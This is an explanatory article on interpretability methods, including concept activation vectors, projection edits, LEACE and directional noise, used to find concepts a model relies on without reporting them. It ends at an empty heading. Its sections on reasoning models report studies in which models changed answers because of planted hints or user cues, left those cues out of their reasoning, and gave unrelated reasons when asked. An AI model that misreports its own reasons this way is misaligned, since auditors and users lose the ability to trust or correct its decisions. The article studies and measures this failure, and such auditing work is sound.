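# Editing and adding noise along concept directions to find what a language model uses but does not report

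## What it means for a model to use a concept without reporting it

An *unreported concept* is one that affects a language model's output but is missing from its written reasoning, or from its answer when someone asks for its reasons. For example, a model might base an answer on an applicant's race, or on signs that the prompt is a test, without mentioning it. One use of editing along concept directions, a technique from interpretability research (the study of what neural networks compute internally), is to detect such concepts. A researcher looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that tracks a concept, changes the numbers or adds random noise along that direction, and checks whether the output changes.

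### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An *activation* is that list as it stands at one layer and one token position: a vector h, usually with thousands of entries. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update from that vector and the ones at earlier positions, and adds the update on:

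h_next = h + update

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer puts there stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

A single entry of h rarely means anything by itself. The working assumption in this field, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which the activation is a sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ with one vector for each concept present. In the classic example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, subtracting the word vector for "women" from the one for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting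 "queen" from "king", so the difference seems to represent gender. Scaling such a difference to length one gives a *concept direction* v, a unit vector along which activations vary with the presence of the concept. The dot product v·h then measures how much of the concept an activation contains.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis (some features are linear) from a strong one (all of them are), and finds much better support for the weak form. It also describes superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles, and editing one concept may disturb another. Some directions even carry several unrelated meanings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*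 (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. Finding an unreported concept requires only the weak form, since only the suspected concept needs a usable direction. But the weak form doesn't specify which concepts have one, so each concept has to be checked separately.

### One loan application, three claims

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse. The concept is *present* if someone can decode it from the activation. It is *used* if changing it changes the output. It is *reported* if the model names it in its reasoning or when asked for its reasons.

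An invented loan decision shows how they come apart. Suppose that the activation just before the decision has only four numbers, each standing for one concept (real activations are never this tidy). The applicant's finances score 0.4. The other three numbers are all 1, because the applicant is over sixty, lives in a remote town and applied in December. Suppose also that the later layers compute

score = finances − 0.5 × over sixty

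and approve the loan if the score is above zero. Here it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the model rejects the application. Its written reasoning blames weak finances and the remote town.

| Concept | Present? | Used? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | yes | yes: raising 0.4 to 0.8 gives 0.3, approve | yes |
| Over sixty | yes | yes: setting 1 to 0 gives 0.4, approve | no |
| Remote town | yes | no: the score stays at −0.1 | yes |
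| December | yes | no: the score stays at −0.1 | no |

Age is the unreported concept. The remote town is the opposite failure, and it matters too: an auditor who trusted the written reasons would go looking for a geographic bias that isn't there, and would miss the one about age. Every concept in the table is present, so presence does nothing to tell them apart. (A concept can also affect the output without showing up as a direction at all. Bartoszcze and colleagues mention evidence that a network playing a board game encoded the state of the board in a highly non-linear way, which a search for directions would miss.)

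### The test in five steps

1. Choose a concept that might affect the decision.
2. Find its direction. The usual way is to collect activations from inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, and then take the average difference or train a linear classifier on them.
3. Intervene on the activation while the model is running. A *projection edit* sets the component along v to a chosen value a and leaves the rest alone: h′ = h − (v·h)v + a·v. *Steering* adds a multiple of v. *Directional noise* adds random perturbation only, or mostly, along v, so that later layers can no longer rely on what was there.
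4. Compare the outputs with and without the intervention, over many inputs.
5. Compare the result with the model's own account. If the output moved and the account doesn't name the concept, the concept is a candidate for an unreported one.

Step 2 is harder than it seems because the direction that best reads a concept may not be the one that best changes it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes earlier work that defined a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles between directions that puts reading and steering in the same geometry, which ordinary angles are not guaranteed to do.

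Stopping after step 2 would take much less work, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the concept. The classifier from that step, called a probe, often reaches high accuracy, though the residual stream can carry information that no later part of the model uses, like the month in the loan example. A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe for age could be detecting the length of the applicant's credit history. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore rely on experiments that manipulate a representation to support the claim that networks use it and don't just passively encode a correlation.

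Probes can still give very good warning of what a model will do. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a planted hint about as well as a second language model that read the full reasoning. But a probe could do this by detecting how hard the question is or how persuasive the hint is. Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities from the probe detecting use of the hint itself.

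### Why asking the model does not settle it

The other easy option is to ask the model. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting a known cause for the models' answers. They gave three reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before answering) 50 requests, such as one for a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without intervention, the models included an expected item, in this example Einstein, in over 99% of lists. Hao and colleagues then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a motive for leaving the item out. After that, the item appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the motive.

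The models were then asked why the item was missing. They disclosed the planted motive in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when it was extreme (hatred of humans), and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was mild, such as Einstein's name having become a tool of propaganda. The other replies often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

These disclosure rates are lower bounds because the judge applied a strict criterion. Hao and colleagues also seem to have asked the question for every sample with a planted motive, including those where the model kept the item. With mild motives, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item 44% of the time, so its 35.3% disclosure rate could be as high as 63% among the lists that changed. Including the unchanged lists makes little difference for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three models, which disclosed least.

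A model's statement that it used a concept is hardly more conclusive than its denial. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes experiments that pushed models towards acknowledging cues, and notes that a new acknowledgment may name a factor that did not affect the answer.

### How often reasoning leaves out a cue that changed the answer

The standard experiment goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the answers shifted while the written reasoning didn't mention the feature. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a large version on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same randomly chosen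 wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another was that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, and another attributed the option to a stolen answer key.

Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. The five hints that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 such cases. A separate language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, so about three in ten changed answers came without an acknowledgment. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and model size explained little of the variation. It also varied widely with the kind of hint, as models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4% of the time but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

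The 69.7% figure is less solid than its decimal suggests, because it depends on the classifier. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 cases and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The results for the professor hint show why the rates differ. A method that mostly looks for key phrases counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, while a stricter judge, which counted a case only if the hint appeared as a reason for the answer, found 53.9%. The models almost always mentioned the professor but much less often presented the professor as a reason. Researchers therefore need to define "reported" before measuring it, and the more useful definition for an auditor is that the model gives the concept as a reason for its answer.

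Whether a model counts as reporting a concept also depends on which text the auditor reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 responses that matched the hint. In 55.4% of them, hint-related keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The keywords include common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear without referring to the hint, so the 11.8% may well be too low.

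The most recent measurement tests models in a setting closer to everyday use than planted exam hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of which side the user favours. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. In a separate check on 11 of the models, each identified the favoured side correctly more than 80% of the time, so failure to read the cue is unlikely to explain the results.

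Gema and colleagues then measured how often an answer took the user's side while the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. This measure is F × (1 − R), where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. On all 15 models, it was higher for tool outputs than for user messages, by 0.03 to 0.21. It reached 0.247, or about one answer in four, for two of the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, when the cue was raw material from a tool and the models ran at their lower reasoning setting. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user on seven of them, but on four of those seven this was mainly because the reasoning about user messages became less complete. The comparison answers, given without any cue, took no firm side. This makes the cue a likely cause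 of the side taken but doesn't prove it for each answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that nobody had planted. They had a language model propose concepts that might sway a decision, then rewrote each input in two versions that differed in the concept. They flagged a concept if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model being tested cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. The pipeline also flagged hidden race and gender effects in hiring.

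All these experiments change the prompt and leave the activations alone, but it is hard to rewrite a text so that only one concept changes. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, discarded 42% of their candidate concepts in a quality check. Some concepts also have no specific text to rewrite. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may depend on the style of the whole prompt rather than on any sentence an experimenter could delete. Editing the activations avoids the rewriting, but the experimenter has to have the right direction for the concept.

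### Shortcuts

Researchers met the same problem earlier in image classifiers, where it is starker because a classifier outputs a label and no reasons. They call a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can score well by using the background and then fail on a landbird in front of a lake. A photographer's signature is also a shortcut if it appears only on the waterbird photographs.

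Training doesn't prevent the network from using the background to label birds. The network receives images and labels but isn't told what makes a bird a waterbird, and if the background is easier to learn than the bird's shape, training tends to favour the background. Finding the background in the network's activations wouldn't prove that the network uses it, since a network can represent water without using it to choose the label. The network gives no written reasons to compare against, so the only thing left to establish was whether it used the background.

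## Finding a shortcut direction in an image classifier and removing it

A researcher can test whether a bird classifier uses the background by fixing the background's part of the activation at one value for every photograph and seeing which labels change. This requires a direction for the background. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the standard way to find such a direction, which they called a *concept activation vector*.

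### Fitting a concept activation vector

The procedure splits the network in two at a chosen layer. The researcher collects images that contain the concept and images that don't, runs both sets through the lower half, and records each image's activation vector h. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This is often a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary with the widest possible gap between the sets. The classifier computes w·h + β and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and scaling it to length one gives the concept activation vector.

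The vector's meaning depends heavily on the choice of images. If the images with water all show waterbirds and the images without it all show landbirds, the classifier can separate them by bird shape, and the vector will mix shape with background. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that both sets should therefore usually come from the same class, for example waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

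Sometimes no choice of images can isolate the direction of a shortcut. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), every picture with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so a vector fitted on those pictures can't separate the corners from the garment. When Anders and colleagues removed this vector at a late layer, the classifier relied less on the blue stole and, if anything, more on the corners.

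The choice of layer also matters. In the same experiments, simple shortcuts that always occupy the same pixels, such as a grey border, were easiest to isolate in early layers. Late layers were best for isolating shortcuts that vary in position and appearance, such as the mannequin heads in many pictures of stoles.

Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure sensitivity without editing anything. They took the gradient of a class score with respect to the activation, computed its dot product with the vector, and measured the share of images in that class for which the result was positive. A share near 0.5 suggests the concept has little consistent influence on the class. The gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change, and that prediction can be wrong about the concept if the vector represents it poorly.

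### Filter and pattern

The weight vector of a good classifier can point in a different direction from the one in which the concept moves activations. Suppose an activation has two entries,

h = (c + e, e)

where c is the amount of water in the picture and e is its brightness. Water affects only the first entry, while brightness affects both. To read off the water, a classifier has to subtract the second entry from the first, because (c + e) − e = c. Its weights are therefore (1, −1). But adding water to the picture changes the activation by a multiple of (1, 0).

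Researchers call (1, −1) the *filter* and (1, 0) the *pattern*. The filter's second entry is −1 only to cancel brightness, the *distractor*, which is unrelated to water but would otherwise affect the reading.

The difference matters when someone edits the activation. If c = 2 and e = 1, then h = (3, 1). Removing the component along the filter subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (2, 2), or (e + c/2, e + c/2) in general, so half of the water remains in each entry. Removing the component along the pattern leaves (0, 1), or (0, e) in general, which doesn't depend on the water.

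The filter edit can also mislead a researcher who checks it with the old classifier. The classifier computes 2 − 2 = 0 on the edited activation, and would compute zero for any amount of water, so the water appears to be gone. But a later layer that uses only the first entry would still receive half of it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought this distinction to concept activation vectors from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues had described it in 2014. They estimate the pattern from the covariance between the activation and the concept label t:

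p = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

For a yes-or-no label, p points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. It is the better estimate for editing and also the simpler one, since it requires no classifier or tuning. It still depends on a sensible choice of images. If bright pictures in the sample tend to contain more water, the difference between the averages includes brightness, and p tilts away from (1, 0).

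Pahde and colleagues tested both estimates on pairs of images that differed only in a planted concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They used the difference between the two images' activations as the true direction. The pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was on all three of their controlled datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG-16. The pattern is therefore the better choice for changing a concept, although the filter was better at detecting which images contained it.

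### The projection edit

Let u be whichever direction the researcher has chosen, scaled to length one, and let b be the new value for the component along u. The projection edit is then

h′ = h − u(u·h − b)

Afterwards u·h′ = b for every image.

If a later step computes a linear score w·h, the edit turns it into

w·h′ = w·h − (w·u)(u·h) + (w·u)b

The last term is the same for every image. The choice of b therefore can't bring back any difference between images along u, but it can push all of their scores up or down together. The common choices are:

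- **b = 0** deletes the component. Zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. If images without water average 5 along u, an edited activation with 0 there may be unlike anything the later layers met in training.
- **b = the average over images without the concept** makes every image look, along u, like a typical image without it.
- **b = the average over images with the concept** makes the concept look present everywhere.
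- **b = the average over all images** removes the variation and keeps the overall level.

Researchers later used this kind of affine edit, a projection plus a constant, on race and gender directions in language models. Another option is directional noise, which adds random variation to the component along the direction instead of setting it to a constant.

### When the erasure is complete

Linear erasure of a concept is complete when no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activation with a lower loss (cross-entropy, for example) than a classifier that always gives the same answer. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that this happens exactly when the covariance between the edited activation and the concept label is zero. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that images with and without it have the same average activation.

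Under this condition, the pattern is the right direction for a projection edit. The edit leaves a covariance of Cov(h, t) − u(u·Cov(h, t)), which is zero only if u points along Cov(h, t), the direction of the pattern. Projecting out the filter in the example above leaves half of the covariance in each entry.

LEACE is also the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that meets the condition. For a single yes-or-no concept it has the form

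h′ = h − p · w·(h − μ) / (w·p)

where p is the pattern, w is the filter from a least-squares classifier and μ is the average activation. The filter measures how much of the concept is there, and the edit then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, if water and brightness are independent and both average zero, the filter reads 2 from (3, 1), and subtracting 2 × (1, 0) gives (1, 1). This is exactly the activation the picture would have had with no water. The plain projection along the pattern gave (0, 1), which also contains no water but has lost the brightness in the first entry.

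The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an entry is +1 or −1 equally often when a concept is present, and 0 when the concept is absent. The entry averages zero in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a single non-linear step could recover the concept by computing the entry's absolute value. The layers after the edit contain many non-linear steps. The guarantee is also specific to the distribution of images used to compute the covariances, and may fail on others.

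### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues built two correction methods on the projection edit and called the pair *Class Artifact Compensation*. Both start by marking which images of one class contain the shortcut.

*Projective* compensation then runs as follows:

1. Record the activations of the marked and unmarked images at layer l and fit a unit vector v.
2. Average the activations of the images without the shortcut to get a reference point z.
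3. Insert an extra layer after layer l that computes h′ = h − v(v·h − v·z), which is the projection edit with b = v·z.
4. Run the network with its original weights.

*Augmentative* compensation uses the opposite reference point, the average of the images with the shortcut. The extra layer adds the shortcut to a randomly chosen share of the training activations from all classes. Training then continues only for the layers after l, because changing the earlier layers might make them represent the shortcut along a new direction that the fitted vector no longer matches.

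A small bird classifier shows why only the augmentative method always requires more training. Let s be the bird's shape, 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let m be 1 if the photograph has a photographer's signature and 0 if not. In the training data the signature appears only on some of the waterbirds. Suppose that the network has learned

score = s + 3m

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive.

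| Photograph | Original score | Projective edit (m = 0) | Augmentative edit before retraining (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, no signature | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Waterbird, signature | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Landbird, no signature | −1 | −1 | 2, wrong |
| Landbird, signature | 2, wrong | −1 | 2, wrong |

The projective edit moves every photograph to m = 0, where the network already had examples of both classes and learned to separate them. The augmentative edit moves photographs to m = 1, where all the training examples were waterbirds, so the network classifies every photograph as a waterbird. More training fixes this because the signature now appears on both kinds of bird and no longer predicts the label, so the weight of 3 shrinks towards zero. Only a random share of the training photographs should get the signature. If they all had it, the network could keep the weight of 3, lower all its scores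 by 3, and then fail on photographs without a signature unless the extra layer stayed in place.

Anders and colleagues state that projective compensation can avoid retraining only if all other concepts lie at right angles to v and images without the shortcut barely vary along v. Delzer and Bender doubt that the first condition holds when data are scarce or the network's features are entangled. They add that whether the method can avoid retraining depends on how the shortcut is distributed in the training data. The edit also applies to every class at once, so removing water may help with birds but hurt a class such as "lakeside", for which water is relevant evidence.

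### What the edits did on planted and natural shortcuts

Anders and colleagues first planted a shortcut in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained a network on data in which 20% of the images of that digit had a distinctive colour. All the networks scored about 99% on test images coloured in the same way as the training data. When every test image had the colour, some networks fell to about 10%, the score for always giving the same digit, while others lost very little accuracy. The networks therefore relied on the colour to very different degrees, although their training data had the same flaw. After augmentative compensation, all of them did nearly as well when every image had the colour as they did on the normal test images.

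On ImageNet, they fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 classes for ten epochs (passes through the training data), with and without augmentative compensation. One shortcut was a pattern of cut lines that appears on many pictures of jigsaw puzzles. When they added the pattern to every validation image, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, while the compensated network's recovered to about 50%. Heatmaps, which spread a prediction's score back over the pixels, had also marked a watermark common on pictures of garbage trucks as important. But adding the watermark to every image hardly affected either network, so it seems to have mattered less than the heatmaps indicated.

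To test projective compensation, they added the shortcut to the activations rather than the pixels, by adding the vector for mannequin heads at an intermediate layer when the model processed images of other things. Scores were scaled so that each image's largest score was 1. The average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Projective compensation brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11.

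The recovery is weak evidence that v represents the shortcut, because the edit removes whatever someone adds along v, regardless of what v represents. One test used photographs of skin lesions in which colourful plasters appear only next to one kind of benign mole. Adding the plaster vector at a late layer cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of the benign mole from 0.51 to 0.94, as expected if the vector represented plasters. Adding it at the input layer lowered both probabilities, so it evidently didn't represent plasters there. The projection edit still undid most of the damage, raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and also used heatmaps to check which parts of the image the vector responded to.

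Their last case, a network that classifies faces as male or female, is the most instructive for an auditor. Men in the data often wear shirt collars and women rarely do. Adding the collar vector and then removing it at a late layer left the average probability of "male" at 0.40, below the 0.51 for the untouched images. The network may have relied heavily on collars, or the vector may have contained more than collars. The heatmaps support the second explanation, because the vector also responded to uncovered ears. The vector also worked poorly on women with collars, possibly because it was fitted only on images of men. Taking both sets of images from one class keeps the class itself out of the vector, but the vector may then not work on other classes.

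### Better directions, and an independent comparison

Pahde and colleagues tested whether a more accurate direction leads to a better correction. They used a third method in the family, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation, which retrains the network instead of using a projection. Training adds the penalty (g·v)², where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, to make the network insensitive to movement along the direction v.

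They put timestamps on only 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset. VGG-16 trained on this data had an accuracy of 0.82 on clean test images, but 0.28 when every test image had a timestamp. The table gives accuracy with a timestamp on every image, before and after correction. "Best filter" is the highest accuracy among four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network | Uncorrected | Support vector filter | Best filter | Pattern |
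|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The pattern gave the highest accuracy on all four networks and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.02. But its advantage over the best filter was large only for VGG-16, and statistically significant only for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0. With the real plasters instead of planted timestamps, the choice of direction hardly affected accuracy. VGG-16 went from 0.75 to 0.79 with the pattern and 0.78 with the support vector filter, and the other three networks stayed within 0.01 of their uncorrected accuracy. Pahde and colleagues point out that the plasters had little effect on ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 even without correction. That doesn't explain the Vision Transformer's accuracy, which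 fell from 0.89 on clean images to 0.82 with plasters and did not recover with any of the directions.

The pattern also improved the sensitivity test. Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of artificial birds in which one body part, such as the wings, was the only valid clue to the class, so a good test had to find the networks sensitive to that part. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the test found the maximum possible sensitivity when it used the pattern, but understated how much the networks depended on the part when it used filters. In ResNet18, it found the maximum with every method.

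Delzer and Bender then compared correction methods under conditions closer to medical practice. Training data were scarce, the shortcut almost always matched the label, and the validation data had the same flaw. They tested projective compensation, Right Reason compensation, a method that retrains on generated counterfactual images, and two standard methods that don't use explanations of the model. They didn't test augmentative compensation, so their study provides no evidence for or against the results for it.

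Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, which supports the overall approach. But the most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses counterfactual images rather than an edit along a direction. Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced it, so an outside check would be useful. The study also found that many of the methods are hard to use in practice because someone has to mark which images contain the shortcut. Automatic marking had trouble with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also contained so few counterexamples that Delzer and Bender couldn't reliably choose settings such as the layer to edit.

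### From correction to disclosure

For a researcher who wants to know what a network uses, the most useful part of a correction is the difference it makes. Anders and colleagues define a network's sensitivity to a shortcut as the average distance between its outputs with and without the edit, taken over images that contain the shortcut. A simpler version uses accuracy:

reliance = accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal

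The test images should have the same correlation between shortcut and label as the training images. If the network was using the shortcut to get answers right, removing it will make some of those answers wrong. On images where the shortcut points to the wrong class, removing it should raise accuracy. Either change is evidence that the network uses the shortcut, as long as the researcher predicts the direction beforehand.

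The fall in accuracy tends to understate reliance. In the bird example, a signed waterbird has a score of 4, of which the signature contributes 3. Removing the signature leaves a score of 1, so the classifier still labels the bird a waterbird and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy falls only when shape alone gives the wrong answer. If a signed waterbird is half hidden in reeds, so that s = −0.5, the score drops from 2.5 to −0.5 and the label flips. If one waterbird in ten is like this, accuracy on waterbirds falls by 10 percentage points, even though the signature raised the score of every waterbird that had one. A researcher should therefore record the scores as well as the labels.

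Anders and colleagues point out that when accuracy falls after an edit, it is hard to tell whether the edit successfully removed the shortcut or disrupted the network in some other way. In their coloured-digit experiments, projecting along random vectors unrelated to colour greatly reduced accuracy. This drop is surprisingly large, since one random direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions should contain very little of an activation. The random vectors may not have had length one, in which case the formula is no longer a projection.

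Retraining makes a correction much less useful for disclosure. Augmentative and Right Reason compensation change the weights of the later layers, so a before-and-after comparison is between two different networks. The retrained network may have learned to use shape where the original couldn't. Projective compensation leaves the original weights alone, so its effect is better evidence about the network under investigation. Anders and colleagues recommend it for a similar purpose, to estimate more fairly how well a network would do without its shortcuts. They don't claim that it makes the network generalise better.

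### Finding shortcuts that nobody has suspected

An edit can test only a concept that someone has thought of. To fit a vector for mannequin heads, for example, someone must first notice that many pictures of stoles contain them. Anders and colleagues found candidate concepts by computing a heatmap for every image in a class and grouping similar heatmaps. A tight, isolated group suggests that the network uses a separate method to recognise those images, but a person still has to judge whether the method is legitimate. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 groups were ordinary pictures of trunks. The third most distinct showed men's bare upper bodies and revealed a shortcut.

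Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes with about 13 hours of human labelling. They worked at the last layer, where a class score is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries. For each class, they multiplied the entries by the class's weights and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training images of that class vary most. The class score then splits exactly into a constant plus one contribution per component:

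score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

For each component, an optimiser altered a grey image to make its contribution as large as possible. A labeller then looked at the resulting image and the five training images in which the contribution was largest. For "hummingbird", one component produced an image of a bird feeder with no bird. The search found 322 such features in 233 classes. To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed only the feature, such as feeders without hummingbirds, and found that several ImageNet networks still gave the class label.

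Neuhaus and colleagues' correction subtracts a component's contribution when it is positive and leaves it unchanged when it is negative. It requires no retraining, and they report a negligible effect on test accuracy. The method is useful for disclosing what a network uses because α gives the feature's exact contribution to the score, but it can't show where in the earlier layers the feature arose.

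In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) present the most recent method, which also needs no labeller to pick out the suspicious components and relies on the network's mistakes instead. They cut patches from the images that the network assigns to a class, and factorise the patches' activations so that each is a sum of about ten concept directions in non-negative amounts. They then move each misclassified image's activation one step along the gradient that would correct the answer, and check which concepts appear or disappear.

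The reasoning is that a landbird mistaken for a waterbird still has the shape of a landbird. What it probably lacks is the usual background, so the correcting step should add vegetation. For a waterbird mistaken for a landbird, the step should take vegetation away. The score of a concept is

S = ½ (net share of missed images where the step adds it + net share of wrongly included images where the step removes it)

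If the step adds vegetation to 70% of the missed landbirds and removes it from 60% of the waterbirds misclassified as landbirds, then S = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything with S above 0.55 as a candidate shortcut.

Vitry and colleagues then set the candidate concepts to zero while the network ran, without changing its weights. They measured accuracy on the network's worst group, the combination of class and shortcut where it is least accurate. On the waterbird photographs, this accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%, so the gain seems to come from the particular concepts the score picked out. A labelling model described the patches for the landbird concept with words such as "bamboo", and those for the waterbird concept with "wave" and "sea". The discovery step used only ordinary class labels, but the researchers had chosen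 their settings partly by checking them against the known backgrounds in this dataset.

A second dataset is a fairer test because the same settings were reused. The network has to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and gender is the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group improved from 43.4% to 53.8%. The random control averaged 45.4%, but its standard error of 17.9 points is too large to show that the choice of concepts mattered. None of the concepts matched gender closely. They included hair length, lips and eye make-up, which each carry some information about gender, so a researcher who had tested only a gender direction might have missed what the network was using.

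The method can't find a shortcut unless the network makes enough informative mistakes on the available images. If the test set has no landbirds on water, the network can't make the error that would reveal its reliance on the background. Retraining with labels for the shortcut also corrects it far better, with reported worst-group accuracies of 87% to 93% on the waterbirds dataset, though those results come from a larger network.

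On coloured digits, the method found directions that matched the colour, but removing them never raised worst-group accuracy and in one setting lowered it from 31.2% to 15.0%. Vitry and colleagues suspect that those directions also contained part of the digits' shape. The network did rely on colour, but if the edit also removed shape information, the change in accuracy does not measure how strongly the network relied on colour.

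## Adding noise along a direction

Directional noise adds a random amount along the direction, positive as often as negative, so the component keeps its average but no longer gives later layers reliable information. Unlike a projection edit, it needs no replacement value. If the output varies a lot from one random draw to the next, the network is sensitive to that component.

### What noise measures

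Let f(h) be a single output number, such as the score for approving a loan, and let u be a unit vector. Noise changes the activation to

h′ = h + εu

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. For small ε, the output changes in proportion to its slope along u:

f(h′) ≈ f(h) + ε(u·∇f)

Only ε varies between draws, and its variance is s². Therefore

Var f(h′) ≈ s²(u·∇f)²

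For example, let the output be f = 2a + 0.5b, where a and b are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions. If the noise has standard deviation s = 0.5, adding it along a gives the output a standard deviation of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and adding it along b gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The output is four times as sensitive to a as to b.

Independent noise of that size along both directions gives a variance of 1.0² + 0.25² = 1.0625, or a standard deviation of 1.03, which is barely different from the result for a alone. Adding noise in every direction at once can therefore show that the output is sensitive to some direction, but not which one.

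The square in the formula removes the sign. If f were −2a + 0.5b, noise along a would still give a standard deviation of 1.0. An edit does give the sign, because lowering a by 1 lowers the first output by 2 and raises the second by 2. (A researcher who records every draw can recover the sign by checking whether high draws go with high outputs. But each draw is then just a small steering edit of known size.)

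The average output is also worth recording because noise shifts it by about ½s² times the curvature of f along u. If f = a² and a is 0, the slope is zero, so the slope-based variance formula gives zero, but noise with s = 0.5 still raises the average output from 0 to 0.25.

When the noise is very small, computing the gradient gives the same information in one backward pass instead of many runs. Adding noise is more useful when the output is a written answer, which has no gradient, or when the noise is so large that the gradient at the starting point predicts its effect poorly.

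Noise and edits can also give different results on the same input. Noise measures how the output responds to changes around the component's current value, while an edit measures the effect of replacing that value. In the earlier loan example, the score was finances − 0.5 × over sixty. For a forty-year-old applicant, the age component is already 0, so deleting it doesn't change the score. Noise with s = 0.5 still gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25, which shows that the model would respond to the age component if it were not 0.

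### Autoencoders as shortcut detectors

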